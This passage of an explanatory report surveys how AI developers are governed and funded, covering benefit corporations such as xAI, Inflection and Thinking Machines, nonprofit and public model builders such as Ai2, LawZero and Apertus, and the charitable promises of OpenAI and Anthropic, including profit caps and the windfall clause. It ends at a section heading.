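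Some smaller or newer companies have also chosen to be public benefit corporations (PBCs). Inflection AI was one when Microsoft hired away most of its staff.

| Company | Arrangement | Date | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepMind | Ethics board agreed with Google | 2014 | Talks on legal autonomy ended in 2021; part of Google |
| Anthropic | PBC, later with a trust | 2021 | In force |
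| Inflection AI | PBC | Founded 2022 | Much smaller since most staff left for Microsoft in 2024 |
| xAI | Nevada benefit corporation | April 2023 | Status ended May 2024; now SpaceXAI, part of SpaceX |
| Thinking Machines Lab | PBC with strong founder control | Launched 2025 | Released its first model in July 2026 |
| OpenAI Group | PBC controlled by a nonprofit | October 2025 | In force |
| Discovery Loop | PBC | Announced August 2026 | New company |

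### DeepMind's ethics board

DeepMind's founders tried to protect their mission with a contract. Google bought the London laboratory for $600 million in January 2014, according to *DeepMind and Google*, an article in The Economist's magazine *1843*. Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's co-founder and chief executive, wanted a say in how Google would use the technology, and an independent ethics board was reportedly a condition of the sale.

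According to 9to5Google's summary of the magazine's reporting, Google and DeepMind signed an Ethics and Safety Review Agreement in the year before the sale, which was supposed to prevent Google from unilaterally taking control of DeepMind's intellectual property. If DeepMind ever created AGI, the ethics board would have sole control of it. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee has less power, since it can halt a release but does not control the model.

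Outsiders could not tell whether the board did anything. The Guardian repeatedly asked DeepMind and Google about it and got one answer on the record. At a press conference in January 2016, Hassabis said "We have convened our ethics board, that's progressing very well", and added that it was an internal board. DeepMind would not say who the members were or what they discussed. *Demis Hassabis on the New Coming Age*, a July 2026 commentary, quotes a timeline by the AI researcher Andreas Kirsch in which the board held one informal meeting in 2015 and DeepMind then effectively abandoned it. Both accounts could be true if Hassabis was referring to that meeting.

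DeepMind's leaders spent years negotiating with Google for a separate legal structure. The Wall Street Journal reported in May 2021 that they had considered a legal structure used by nonprofits, because they thought no single company should control powerful AI. Google ended the talks that year without agreeing to a separate structure.

The 2014 agreement was hard to enforce because Google owned DeepMind. A subsidiary can in principle sue its parent for breach of contract, but its directors would have to authorise the lawsuit, and the parent normally chooses the directors. The founders may have had their own rights if they signed the agreement personally, but the public and DeepMind's employees had none. OpenAI's safety committee also depends on a contract, but the OpenAI Foundation can replace the directors of the company the contract restrains.

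Hassabis came to think that DeepMind should build trust with Google rather than keep bargaining for legal protection. "Safety isn't about governance structures," he said. That approach was seriously tested in 2026, when the Pentagon wanted to use Google's models for any lawful purpose. Anthropic had refused to drop its limits on military use, but Google signed an agreement with the Pentagon.

The commentary includes an account by Alex Turner, a DeepMind researcher who resigned over the contract. More than 250 DeepMind employees had signed Turner's petition asking Google's chief scientist, Jeff Dean, to fight the contract. Turner had also proposed a review body, which Hassabis referred to two policy executives. Hassabis, Dean and DeepMind itself had pledged in 2018 not to support the development of lethal autonomous weapons. Google's AI principles excluded weapons and surveillance until 2025,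 when Google dropped the exclusions in a post that Hassabis co-wrote. Hassabis maintains that DeepMind's principles have not changed.

A working ethics board might not have stopped the contract, because its best-documented power concerned AGI, not sales of current models. But the founders' position mattered, because Anthropic's founders ran the company the Pentagon was dealing with and could refuse it, while Hassabis ran one unit of a much larger company whose chief executive could overrule him. It is not publicly known whether the chief executive did so.

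DeepMind has since become more closely tied to Google's management. Axios' *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis is stepping aside* (2026) reported in August that Hassabis was becoming the unit's chairman and Koray Kavukcuoglu would run it as a senior vice president reporting to Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai. Kavukcuoglu said DeepMind's mission to build AI responsibly "does not change", but DeepMind has no shareholders or trustees of its own who could hold him to that.

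### How xAI stopped being a benefit corporation

Musk's company filed articles as an ordinary for-profit corporation on 9 March 2023, according to SilverFlume's *Filing History* (2023), a record from Nevada's online business portal. In April the company amended the articles to become a benefit corporation, Nevada's equivalent of a PBC, whose purpose was to create "a material positive impact on society and the environment".

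xAI's purpose was broader than Anthropic's or OpenAI's. It did not mention AI, and would have applied as much to pollution from a data centre as to the behaviour of the company's chatbot, Grok. Nevada's reporting rules were also stricter than Delaware's, which require only a statement to stockholders every two years. The Decoder's *xAI follows OpenAI and Anthropic with benefit corporation structure* reported that xAI would have to publish a report every year and have an outsider assess its performance. According to the Future of Life Institute, the company could omit directors' pay and any financial or proprietary information from the published version.

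xAI amended its charter again in May 2024 and ended its benefit status, apparently without announcing it. That November it joined Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and described itself to the court as a Nevada benefit corporation. It made the same claim as late as May 2025. On 25 August 2025, some 15 months after the change, the legal advocacy group LASST published an account of it.

The lawyers who wrote the court filings may have mistakenly used an old description. Fortune (2025) also listed xAI among the public benefit corporations in May 2025, and a law firm's analysis, JD Supra's *From Algorithms to Altruism*, used the company as its main example of the trend. xAI's reasons for dropping the form are not publicly known.

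Only xAI's investors could realistically have objected, because a company doesn't have to consult its customers or the people living near its data centres about changing its charter. The amendment was in Nevada's public records, yet journalists and lawyers kept repeating the old status for a year. OpenAI could not have changed its structure so quietly, because two attorneys general were examining the terms.

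xAI soon changed again. SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, merged with it in early 2026, and in July it took the name SpaceXAI, according to Moon (2026), in *xAI is now officially known as SpaceXAI*. Benefit status would not have prevented the merger, but xAI's directors would have had to weigh its effects on the public as well as on investors.

Musk testified against OpenAI in 2026 that operating an AI company for profit "creates some safety risk", and agreed that xAI had that risk too, according to Bloomberg Government's *Musk Put on Defensive Over His Financial Commitment to OpenAI*. He also said he did not oppose for-profit AI companies, only turning a nonprofit into one. His position is consistent, since xAI was never a nonprofit, but xAI had given up a legal duty that might have slightly reduced the risk he acknowledged.

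### How Inflection lost its staff

Inflection AI's public benefit form stopped mattering, without the company needing to drop it, when Microsoft hired two of its co-founders, Mustafa Suleyman and Karén Simonyan, and most of its 70 employees in March 2024. Suleyman, who had earlier co-founded DeepMind, now runs Microsoft's AI business. *Microsoft Agreed to Pay Inflection $650 Million While Hiring Its Staff* (Lessin, Mascarenhas and Holmes) reported that Microsoft did not want anyone to see the deal as an acquisition.

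Microsoft's deal with Inflection was legally a non-exclusive licence, so Inflection could still offer its models elsewhere. According to Silicon UK's *Microsoft Pays Inflection AI $650m After Poaching Staff*, Microsoft paid $620 million to use Inflection's technology and another $30 million so that Inflection would not sue over the hiring of its staff. Together the payments came to more than $9 million for each employee Inflection had before the deal. A source quoted by Fast Company Middle East said the total was probably more than $1 billion, including what Microsoft would pay the people it hired.

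Inflection used the licence fee to pay its investors. Hu and Varghese, in *Microsoft pays Inflection $650 million in licensing deal while poaching top talents*, reported that Greylock, Dragoneer and some others would get back 1.5 times what they had put in. Fast Company Middle East says this was the return for first-round investors. Mascarenhas and Holmes, in *Microsoft-backed Inflection Arranges Unusual Payout for Startup’s Investors*, reported that all the investors would at least recover their money, and described what remained of Inflection as "a shell of its former self".

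Inflection's board still had to balance investors' returns against the public benefit when it agreed to the licence. But it could not stop the founders and most of the staff from resigning. The directors could either take Microsoft's money or refuse it and keep a company with few people left to run it. Even directors who cared only about the mission might have taken the money.

Only Inflection's larger stockholders could have sued over its mission, and they had little reason to, because they were getting their money back, in some cases with a profit. A lawsuit might have raised questions about Reid Hoffman, who had co-founded Inflection and sat on Microsoft's board. The law strongly protects PBC directors' decisions only if the directors have no conflicting interest, so it would have mattered whether Hoffman voted on the deal on Inflection's behalf, but there is no public record of whether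 he did.

Microsoft had made OpenAI's employees a similar offer four months earlier, but at Inflection the hiring went through. The former Inflection employees' new work belonged to Microsoft, an ordinary company with no duty to pursue Inflection's public benefit.

### Newer companies with the form

Mira Murati, who briefly ran OpenAI during the crisis of November 2023, launched Thinking Machines Lab as a PBC in February 2025. Axios' *Mira Murati debuts Thinking Machines Lab, her AI startup* (2025) quotes the company's aim of building systems that "work with people collaboratively", in contrast to start-ups focused on fully autonomous AI. The company also wants to make AI more accessible, understandable and customisable, according to eWeek, which reported that it had already hired about 30 researchers and engineers. The company stated these aims at its launch, but a court would look at the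 public benefit named in its certificate of incorporation.

Murati reportedly has enough votes to outvote the rest of Thinking Machines Lab's board. Fortune's *The new extreme in founder-friendly deals* (2025) adds that the founding team's shares reportedly carry 100 times the votes of standard shares. The venture investor Nnamdi Okike told Fortune that such power over a board is rare and defeats the board's purpose, because the other directors no longer have a real say in decisions such as when to sell the company. If the reports are accurate, the other directors could not fire Murati as OpenAI's board fired Sam Altman. The company's commitment to its public benefit would therefore depend largely on Murati's own commitment to it.

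Murati's strong control over Thinking Machines did not stop staff from leaving. In January 2026, several key employees, including chief technology officer Barret Zoph, returned to OpenAI within about a week (Kahn and Goldman, 2026, *Wave of defections from former OpenAI CTO Mira Murati’s $12 billion startup*). The company still released its first AI model in July (Ghaffary, 2026, *Murati’s Thinking Machines releases first AI model for broad use*).

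Jeff Dean left Google in August 2026 to found Discovery Loop, a PBC that will focus on scientific discoveries. Prominent Google researchers Sanjay Ghemawat, Oriol Vinyals and Quoc Le joined him. Google has invested in the company and will supply its computing power, as Microsoft did for OpenAI.

Smaller companies use the form too. Elicit, which makes an AI tool for finding and summarising scientific papers, became a PBC in 2023 when it separated from the nonprofit Ought. Its stated mission is to scale up good reasoning. Goodfire, one of the four outside organisations now assessing OpenAI's models, is a PBC that studies how AI models work internally. Both companies sell products closely tied to their public benefit, so they may face fewer conflicts between mission and revenue than a company deciding whether to release a dangerous model.

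Most AI companies that are public benefit corporations are private, and Delaware does not require them to publish their benefit reports, so they can share the reports only with their investors.

### A stricter European form

French law requires closer checks on what a company does with its mission. Since 2019, a French company has been able to call itself a *société à mission* (a company with a mission) if its articles state a purpose and specific social and environmental objectives. It must set up a committee with at least one employee on it to follow its progress, though a small company can appoint one person instead. An independent body then checks whether the company is meeting its objectives and publishes its opinion.

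If the company fails to keep its commitments, a public prosecutor or anyone with a legitimate interest can ask a court to stop it from using the title. For example, if a French AI company promised to test its models before release and then didn't, someone who owned none of its shares could ask a court to take the title away. Outsiders have no similar right against a Delaware PBC.

But the only penalty under the French form is losing the title, and a company that loses it can go on selling its models. Shareholders also still choose the directors. None of the eight developers that the Future of Life Institute compared is French, so none of them has tried the form.

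### Why companies choose or avoid the form

Explaining why he left a public company, Dean told The New York Times that Discovery Loop might make decisions that are not in its purest financial interest, Axios reported. An ordinary company can do this to some extent, but Lawfare, a website on law and national security, notes that legal and social norms still push its managers towards profit. A nonprofit avoids much of that pressure but cannot sell shares. A public benefit corporation can sell shares and still state openly that profit is not its only aim.

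Some observers suspect the form is mostly good publicity. Gizmodo's *Elon Musk's xAI Jumps on the Bandwagon of Rich Startups* complained that every AI start-up had an unusual structure that "benefits society", while nobody wanted to discuss how it benefited the founders. xAI's later conduct supports the suspicion, since the company kept the reputation of a benefit corporation for more than a year after giving up the duties. Dean's case is harder to dismiss as publicity, because he could have stayed at Google or started an ordinary company, though Discovery Loop is too new to show whether he was sincere.

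There is only weak evidence that being a public benefit corporation makes it much harder to raise money, although the usual argument against the form is that investors will dislike it. Altman said in May 2025 that it would "maybe be easier" for OpenAI to raise money as a "fully normal company", but that its mission ruled this out. However, Thinking Machines Lab reached a $12 billion valuation before it had released a model, and Anthropic raised the price of its shares just before they were listed. Investors may expect the public benefit duty to make little difference to their returns.

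Hassabis's more fundamental objection is that trust between leaders matters more than legal structure. If he is right, a company gains little by changing its form. DeepMind's experience is poor support for that view, because its staff had no one to appeal to when Google signed a contract many of them opposed. But Inflection was a public benefit corporation and still lost its chief executive and most of its employees.

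AI companies have kept adopting the form while its spread elsewhere has slowed. NYU Law's *2025-2026 Grunin Tepper Report* (2026), which tracks American laws for socially minded businesses, reports that new legislation has slowed over the past five years. It is not yet clear from the report whether most states that want such laws already have them, or whether legislators and businesses have lost interest.

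## Can AI be developed without private owners?

Every company described so far, including those controlled by a foundation or a trust, has investors who expect a return. A few organisations build or study AI without such investors. OpenAI began this way, but decided in 2019 that it needed more money than donors would give. The organisations in the table have released useful models and tools, but none that compete with the best from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google.

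| Organisation | Legal form | Who chooses its leaders | Main income | Most capable AI release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) | US charity | Its board | A foundation set up by Paul Allen; $152 million over five years from a US agency and Nvidia | Olmo 3.1 (December 2025) |
| LawZero | Canadian nonprofit | Its board | Up to C$300 million from Canada and Germany | None yet |
| Apertus | Project of Swiss public institutions | Two universities, under a board the government mostly elects | CHF 20 million for 2025–2028, plus computing time | Apertus 1.5 (July 2026) |
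| EleutherAI | US nonprofit | Its board | Donations and grants | GPT-NeoX (2022), its largest model |
| Mozilla | US charity that owns companies | The charity's board | Search payments, mostly from Google | Small translation models in Firefox |
| READ-COOP | European cooperative society | Its members | Users' fees | Transkribus, which reads old handwriting |

### The Allen Institute and its main donor

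Paul Allen, a co-founder of Microsoft, set up Ai2 in Seattle in 2014. Ai2 is a 501(c)(3) organisation, a type of American charity that may not distribute profits. Its flagship language models, Olmo, are more open than most models described as open. Many developers publish only a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, but Ai2 also publishes the training data, code and evaluation tools, so outsiders can retrace how it made the model. It released *Olmo 3* in November 2025 and an update three weeks later.

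Ai2's board chooses the chief executive, but its main donor has a lot of influence over what the institute can build. That donor is the $3.1 billion Fund for Science and Technology, which was set up under instructions Allen left. In March 2026 GeekWire reported, citing people familiar with the situation, that the fund was replacing its general annual support with grants for specific proposals. Those people expected the fund to favour practical uses of AI over building open models. The fund replied that Ai2's mission was unchanged and that its own plans were still in development. A donor that funds individual proposals can change a laboratory's direction without a vote by declining to fund its next model.

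That month Ali Farhadi, the chief executive, left to work on larger models. Ai2's chair, Bill Hilf, told GeekWire that it was "really hard to do extreme-scale model work inside of a nonprofit". He thought the directors had to decide whether trying to keep pace was the best use of charitable money. GeekWire reported that by May at least ten former staff, including the core of the Olmo team, had joined Microsoft. They went to work for Mustafa Suleyman, who had come to Microsoft from Inflection.

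Ai2 lost staff even though it had no shareholders. Its structure may have made the problem worse, since a charity cannot offer researchers shares that might one day be worth millions.

Ai2 has found other backers. The US National Science Foundation promised $75 million over five years for open scientific models, and the chip company Nvidia promised $77 million in funding and infrastructure, according to Jon Peddie Research. The public money has been slow to arrive. Ai2 spent only $2.33 million of federal awards in 2025, across all agencies, according to federal audit data reproduced in ProcurementExpress' *Audit 407615* (2026). In November 2026, Google gave Ai2 about $5 million and $1.8 million in cloud credits to turn a Google weather model into an open tool for projecting climate change (Bishop, *Ai2 gets $5M from Google*, 2026).

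### LawZero and two governments

The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio launched LawZero in Montreal in June 2025. The Decoder reported that he doubted commercial laboratories such as OpenAI would stay true to their original missions. LawZero is developing "Scientist AI", which is meant to make predictions without pursuing goals of its own. One planned use is to guard other AI systems by estimating the probability that an agent's next action will do harm, and blocking the action if the probability is too high (SiliconANGLE, 2025). LawZero set out a mathematical framework for Scientist AI in July 2026, but the system is still in development.

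LawZero started with about $30 million from donors, which Bengio expected to last around 18 months. A later grant from the Gates Foundation helped bring the total above $35 million. In September 2026, LawZero (2026) announced that Canada and Germany would provide up to C$300 million, roughly six times what it had raised before.

LawZero has said it chose to be a nonprofit so that it would be "insulated from market and government pressures". Its insulation from government pressure is harder to believe now that it takes most of its money from governments. *Yoshua Bengio's LawZero receives $300 million backing from Canada and Germany* (2026) quotes Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, who said the investment would help ensure that AI is built "on Canadian terms". LawZero will open an office in Berlin and set up its computing infrastructure in Canada. Neither plan looks harmful to safety research.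 But if LawZero found a product unsafe and one of these governments was promoting the company that made it, that government could withhold part of the money, because the funding is for "up to" C$300 million. Having two government funders reduces this risk a little.

LawZero's board also has ties to the industry. One of the directors it announced in January 2026, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, was then also an Anthropic trustee and is now an Anthropic executive. The others included Bengio, the historian Yuval Noah Harari and the chair, Maria Eitel, who founded the Nike Foundation.

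### Switzerland's public model

ETH Zurich and EPFL, Switzerland's two federal universities, develop Apertus with the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre (CSCS). The latest version, Apertus 1.5, came out on 24 July 2026. The larger of its two models has 70 billion parameters, or adjustable weights. According to Public AI's *With 1.5x the love, from Switzerland* (2026), it accepts images as well as text and can reason through a problem before answering. The developers publish the data, code and weights, and anyone may use the model commercially.

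The Swiss government is indirectly responsible for Apertus. Under the *Federal Act of 4 October 1991 on the Federal Institutes of Technology*, it elects nine members of the ETH Board for four-year terms and can dismiss them for good cause. The presidents of ETH Zurich and EPFL also have seats. The board oversees both universities and allocated CHF 20 million for 2025–2028 to the programme behind Apertus, according to the ETH Board's *ETH Zurich and EPFL enhance collaboration to boost AI in Switzerland*. Three researchers run the Apertus project.

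A Swiss citizen who dislikes Apertus therefore has a way to complain that ChatGPT users lack, but the route is long and the model is a tiny item in the universities' budgets. State funding also creates a risk that officials will want the model to repeat their opinions. Publishing the training data reduces this risk because outsiders can check it for signs of interference.

### Boards that choose themselves, and members who vote

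EleutherAI began in 2020 as a group of volunteers who wanted to build an open equivalent of OpenAI's GPT-3. It became a nonprofit in 2023, with donations from AI companies including Hugging Face and Stability AI. Its largest language model, released in 2022, has 20 billion parameters. Since then it has focused on research, training data and tools for testing models.

Mozilla is unusual because a charity owns its businesses. The Mozilla Foundation holds all the shares of the Mozilla Corporation, which makes the Firefox browser, so no outside investor can claim the profits. In 2023 Mozilla committed $30 million to Mozilla.ai, a start-up that builds open AI tools. The Foundation's directors choose their own successors and control its companies. The OpenAI Foundation has similar powers over directors but owns only about a quarter of its company.

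The Mozilla Foundation owns all of the Mozilla Corporation, but the corporation still depends on Google for most of its revenue. Eric Muhlheim, the corporation's finance chief, testified in a US antitrust case in May 2025 that Firefox brought in about 90% of its revenue, and that Google paid about 85% of that. Roughly three-quarters of the revenue therefore came from one of the largest AI developers. Outsiders do not elect the directors of Mozilla or EleutherAI, and in practice their funders are the ones who can make them change course. A state attorney general can act if the directors misuse charitable money, but not merely because their strategy is poor.

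A cooperative gives that power to its users. READ-COOP, based in Innsbruck, Austria, runs Transkribus, an AI service that turns handwritten historical documents into searchable text. Its members include archives, libraries, universities and individuals. Under the European Union's rules for cooperative societies, each member normally has one vote, however much money it has invested. This works for Transkribus because its members all want the same fairly cheap service. A cooperative that wanted to train a general-purpose model would have to raise much more money from members with less in common.

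### What the budgets buy

Fortune reported in October 2026 that Amazon planned about $220 billion of capital spending for the year, Alphabet up to $205 billion, Microsoft about $170 billion and Meta up to $145 billion. Some of this spending is unrelated to AI, and much of it pays for serving customers, so it is not directly comparable with a research budget. Even so, at this rate Amazon would spend in about six hours the $152 million that Ai2 is due to receive over five years. The Swiss federal government's total spending is less than CHF 100 billion a year.

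Computing time allows a fairer comparison. *Apertus* (2025) reports that the main training run for the first Apertus model used around 6 million GPU-hours (one GPU-hour is an hour's work by one AI chip). The team estimated that the run would take about 90 days on 4,096 chips. *An Engineering Journey Training Large Language Models at Scale on Alps* (2026) notes that countries and large cloud companies have announced data centres with 100,000 chips. One of these could supply 6 million GPU-hours in two and a half days.

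At $2 per GPU-hour, the training run would have cost about $12 million, which many governments could easily afford. It took about 6.7 × 10²⁴ calculations, roughly a third of what outside researchers think OpenAI used for GPT-4, released in 2023. So a public body can pay for a model on this scale, but the leading companies passed that scale years ago.

The Swiss team saved money on version 1.5 by training the first model further instead of starting again. *Apertus 1.5* (2026) puts the logged part of that training at roughly 2 million GPU-hours. That figure leaves out evaluation, experiments and the last stages of training, so the total was higher.

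### Useful work behind the frontier

Imanol Schlag, one of the project's leaders, told CSCS (2026) that "Apertus is not about competing with frontier models from private companies". Some of its uses don't require the world's best model. The canton of Ticino uses a version of it to translate sensitive government documents without sending them to a commercial provider, and a news site in Basel uses it to search years of cantonal parliament transcripts for politicians who have contradicted themselves.

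Public and nonprofit developers also have more reason to serve languages with few paying customers. The first Apertus model trained on text in more than 1,000 languages, including Romansh, which only tens of thousands of people speak. Mozilla's Common Voice project collects volunteers' recordings in more than 100 languages, which anyone can use to build speech recognition. A model may still handle a language poorly after training on it, and the smallest languages may have very little text to learn from.

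Openness helps research most when researchers want to know how a model came to behave as it does. Ai2 lists outside studies that used its models to find gaps in medical knowledge, trace the origins of a model's reasoning, and examine how it reuses human writing. A researcher who wants to know whether a model is copying a book needs to search its training data, which commercial developers rarely publish. On 30 November 2026 Ai2 released Olmicro, five small models with snapshots saved throughout training. Ai2 presented it as a successor to suites such as EleutherAI's Pythia (2023). EleutherAI's testing software has also become a common way to compare language models.

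These results may not carry over to the most capable systems. The largest Olmicro model has 2.7 billion parameters, and researchers cannot learn from a model that small how a much stronger one would behave if it tried to deceive them. Open release also carries a safety risk. OpenAI's safety committee can halt a model before release, and the company can withdraw one afterwards, but no board can recall weights that people have already downloaded. That risk matters little for Apertus today but would matter much more for a public frontier model.

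### Is a public alternative needed?

Supporters of public development think society should not depend on a few companies for a technology it uses everywhere. *An Engineering Journey* argues that science needs open models so that researchers can reproduce results, and that countries need models that comply with their own data rules. Canada and Germany formed an alliance in February 2026 partly to "reduce strategic technology dependencies", according to the Government of Canada's *Canada and Germany sign AI joint declaration and launch Sovereign Technology Alliance* (2026). Customers who relied on Anthropic's two most powerful models lost access in June 2026, when the US government ordered their suspension. No outside party can switch off a copy of Apertus that a canton runs on its own computers.

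Sceptics reply that the public alternatives rely on the same suppliers. Apertus was trained on Nvidia chips, Nvidia provides half of Ai2's largest grant, and Google pays for most of Mozilla. This is a strong objection to calling them "sovereign", but Nvidia cannot easily take back chips that CSCS already owns, whereas Google could decline to renew its contract with Mozilla. A more awkward objection is that Chinese companies give away the weights of models stronger than Apertus. A canton could run one of those on its own machines too, so Apertus's main advantage is that outsiders can check what went into it.

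Hilf is probably right that a charity cannot keep pace at the frontier. A group of large countries could spend far more than Switzerland has, but none of the projects described here has had that much money. And a well-governed public model does not stop a company from releasing a dangerous one. LawZero is trying to get round this problem by building Scientist AI, a safeguard that commercial developers could attach to their own systems. Even if it works, developers would have to choose to use it, or governments would have to require them to.

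## What have AI companies promised to share, and how binding are the promises?

Public and nonprofit developers cannot afford to keep up with the leading AI companies, so apart from taxes, the public's share of AI profits depends on what those companies and their owners agree to give away. OpenAI and Anthropic have made some of the largest charitable promises in history. Few of these promises set a date, and only some give anyone the right to sue if the money is never paid.

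### OpenAI's profit cap

When OpenAI first sold equity to investors in 2019, it capped their returns at 100 times what they had put in, and it expected to set lower caps in later rounds. An investor who put in $10 million could receive no more than $1 billion. If the stake would otherwise have earned $3 billion, the other $2 billion would have gone to OpenAI's nonprofit.

A hundredfold return over ten years equals about 58% a year, so early investors could still become rich under the cap. The Economist reported in 2023 that OpenAI had also loosened its caps, which would rise by 20% a year from 2025. If the hundredfold cap rose at that rate, it would exceed 600 times the original investment after ten years, and the same $10 million could return about $6.2 billion.

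The caps on investors' returns were terms of their agreements with OpenAI, which made them much more binding than a public pledge. But OpenAI was still losing money when it abolished the caps in 2025, so the nonprofit never received any profit from them.

### What the nonprofit gained and lost

The 26% of ordinary stock that replaced the OpenAI nonprofit's old claim pays the nonprofit more than that claim would have if OpenAI does fairly well, and less if OpenAI does extremely well.

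Of each further $1 trillion that OpenAI pays out, the nonprofit would receive $260 billion with its original 26% stake. Under the old terms, it would have received about $20 billion while investors were below their caps, and the full $1 trillion once all of them had reached theirs.

The Foundation can also sell ordinary stock or borrow against it now, whereas nobody could have known when, or whether, it would receive profits above the caps. Not For Private Gain, which opposed the restructuring, accepts that the stake lets the nonprofit start spending sooner.

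But the caps did something that grants cannot, because they limited how much wealth and influence investors could gain if OpenAI became exceptionally powerful.

### The windfall clause

O'Keefe, Cihon and colleagues (2020), in *The Windfall Clause*, proposed a promise that any AI company could make. The company would commit in advance to give away part of its profits if they ever became extremely large. The trigger is annual profit as a share of gross world product, which is the value of everything the world produces in a year. Like income tax, the clause has brackets, and the company gives away a larger share of the profit in each higher one. The paper offers this schedule as an illustration:

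| Annual profit as a share of world output | Share of the profit in this bracket given away |
|---|---|
| Up to 0.1% | Nothing |
| 0.1% to 1% | 1% |
| 1% to 10% | 20% |
| Above 10% | 50% |

If world output is $100 trillion, slightly below the real figure, a company with $2 trillion in annual profit would owe nothing on the first $100 billion, 1% of the next $900 billion ($9 billion), and 20% of the remaining $1 trillion ($200 billion). The total is $209 billion, or about a tenth of its profit. A company with $200 billion in profit would owe only $1 billion. Apple and Alphabet have each reported annual profits above $100 billion, so the 1% bracket is within reach of today's companies, but no company has come close to the 20% bracket.

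O'Keefe and colleagues argued that the clause could be a binding contract and that Delaware law would probably allow it. Delaware companies may give to charity, and courts seldom question such gifts when the board can point to some benefit to the company. The clause would benefit a company by earning it goodwill among employees, the public and governments. The expected cost is low when the company signs, because it will probably never earn enough to pay much. Public benefit corporations could justify signing even more easily, since their directors must already consider the public.

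The low expected cost is also a reason for suspicion, since a company could win praise for a promise it never expects to have to keep. It could also try to avoid paying by moving profits to a related company that had not signed. Even without moving profits, a company that spends all its revenue on chips and data centres reports no profit and owes nothing, however valuable its shares are. Rivals that refuse to sign would have more money to invest. A company that earned several percent of world output might also be powerful enough to resist a court.

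Some critics would prefer governments to tax such profits, because voters could decide how to spend the money. A tax would bind every company in a government's jurisdiction. But the largest profits might go to companies in one or two countries, whose governments would have little reason to share the revenue abroad, whereas a windfall clause could send money to any country.

No leading AI company is known to have adopted a windfall clause. OpenAI's profit cap had a similar purpose, but it limited each investor's return and was not tied to world output.

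### What the OpenAI Foundation owns and has given away

| Date | Value of the Foundation's holding |
|---|---|
| October 2025 | About $130 billion |
| December 2025 | $167 billion: $140.2 billion in equity and $26.8 billion in rights to more shares |
| September 2026 | Close to $200 billion |

The December figures come from a tax filing that EconoTimes and other outlets reported a year later. The $26.8 billion is presumably the value of the warrant, the right to extra shares from the 2025 restructuring. If so, the warrant was worth almost a fifth as much as the Foundation's shares. The Foundation has more assets than the Gates Foundation or Harvard University, according to TMTPost's *OpenAI非营利基金会资产达1670亿美元，成为美国资产规模最大的慈善机构*.

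The Foundation's main promise is the $25 billion commitment that Taylor announced when the restructuring closed. It covers health, starting with open medical datasets and funding for scientists, and "AI resilience", meaning technical defences to protect hospitals, banks, power grids and others from the risks of AI. The announcement included no deadline.

So far the Foundation has spent very little compared with what it owns. In 2025 it gave about $41 million to more than 200 organisations, or roughly $1 for every $4,000 of its year-end assets. In March 2026 it said it planned to spend at least $1 billion over the next year. TMTPost reports that by early December it had approved grants totalling that amount over eight months and had paid out several hundred million dollars. It has several months left to pay the rest.

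If the Foundation continued to spend $1 billion a year, the $25 billion would last until about 2051. Not For Private Gain argues that this pace is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's forecasts, since Altman has said he expects the company to have an internal system he would call AGI by the end of 2026. It also notes that US law requires private foundations to pay out about 5% of their assets each year. That would be $10 billion for a charity this size, but the rule does not apply to the OpenAI Foundation.

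A new foundation has good reason to start slowly, because a charity that gives away billions before it has experts will waste some of the money. Not For Private Gain praises the people the Foundation has chosen to lead its grantmaking, including the OpenAI co-founder Wojciech Zaremba for AI resilience and the experienced health funder Jacob Trefethen for life sciences.

Another worry is that the Foundation could pay for things the company would otherwise have bought itself. In June 2026 the Foundation became a founding partner of RAISE US, a nonprofit that helps American workers adapt to AI. Amazon, Anthropic and Microsoft also joined, but they appeared to be using company money. OpenAI has also proposed that AI companies each give the US government a 5% equity stake, without saying whether its own shares would be newly issued or come from the Foundation. New shares would dilute every stockholder,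 but OpenAI's investors would lose nothing if the Foundation supplied the shares.

### Anthropic's Public Benefit Fund

Anthropic announced its own fund a month before its stock market listing. According to *'Voluntary, revocable'* (Canelakes, 2026), the company contributed 846.8 million shares, or 5% of its stock as of 30 June, counting shares it had yet to issue to employees and others. They were worth about $74 billion on 23 November, when the price was $87.64. Anthropic sold new shares in the listing, which reduced the fund's stake to about 4.7%.

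Anthropic's *Investing in the public benefit* (2026) explains that the board may add another 2% of the company each time its value rises by 50% above a baseline. TechCrunch reported that the baseline is the listing price of $83 a share, so the board could first add shares at about $124.50. The company would then be worth around $2.25 trillion, and the extra 2% about $45 billion. This resembles a windfall clause because the public's portion can grow as the company succeeds, and it works even if the company reports no profit. But the board decides each time whether to add the shares, whereas a windfall clause would oblige the company to pay.

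Anthropic owns and completely controls the fund, which is a limited liability company (LLC), not a registered charity. Anthropic chose this form so that it could give in different ways, such as large donations to nonprofits or direct payments to groups of people, perhaps workers who lose their jobs to AI. An American charity has more trouble making some of those payments. But a charity must use its assets for charitable purposes, and a state attorney general can sue if it does not, whereas the fund has no such supervisor.

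Until the fund gives something away, Anthropic's stockholders have not really given anything up, because their company still owns the LLC that holds the shares. Anthropic has not announced when the fund will start making payments. It has promised more detail about the fund's governance in the coming months. Until then, outsiders cannot tell whether anything would stop the company from closing the LLC and taking the shares back.

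The Long-Term Benefit Trust has some indirect influence because it elects most of the directors who decide on additions. Stockholders could also sue, claiming that the board had neglected the public benefit, but they would probably lose.

Anthropic has promised that nobody will use the fund's shares for lobbying or political donations. The promise does not cover the rest of the company's money, and in 2026 Anthropic gave $40 million to Public First Action, a group that campaigns for AI safeguards.

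The company has made smaller cash commitments outside the fund. They include $200 million to study and address AI's effects on jobs, $150 million for fellowships that place people at nonprofits to help those organizations use AI, and $50 million for charities in the San Francisco Bay Area through 2027. The first $500,000 of the Bay Area money has gone to a food bank, a winter shelter and two other local causes.

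### Employees' gifts

About half of Anthropic's employees have pledged some of their shares to charity. The company adds three shares for each one that longer-serving employees pledge, and one share for each one that newer employees pledge. TechCrunch estimated that employees had pledged about $23 billion of stock, which would bring roughly $53 billion in matching gifts at a price of $95 a share.

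This money will probably reach charities before the fund's does, but not immediately. *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (Pollard, 2026) reports that many employees cannot sell or donate most of their shares until spring 2027. Some employees will put their shares in donor-advised funds, accounts at a charity from which the donor recommends grants later. These accounts have no yearly payout requirement, so the shares could stay in them for decades.

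### The founders' 80%

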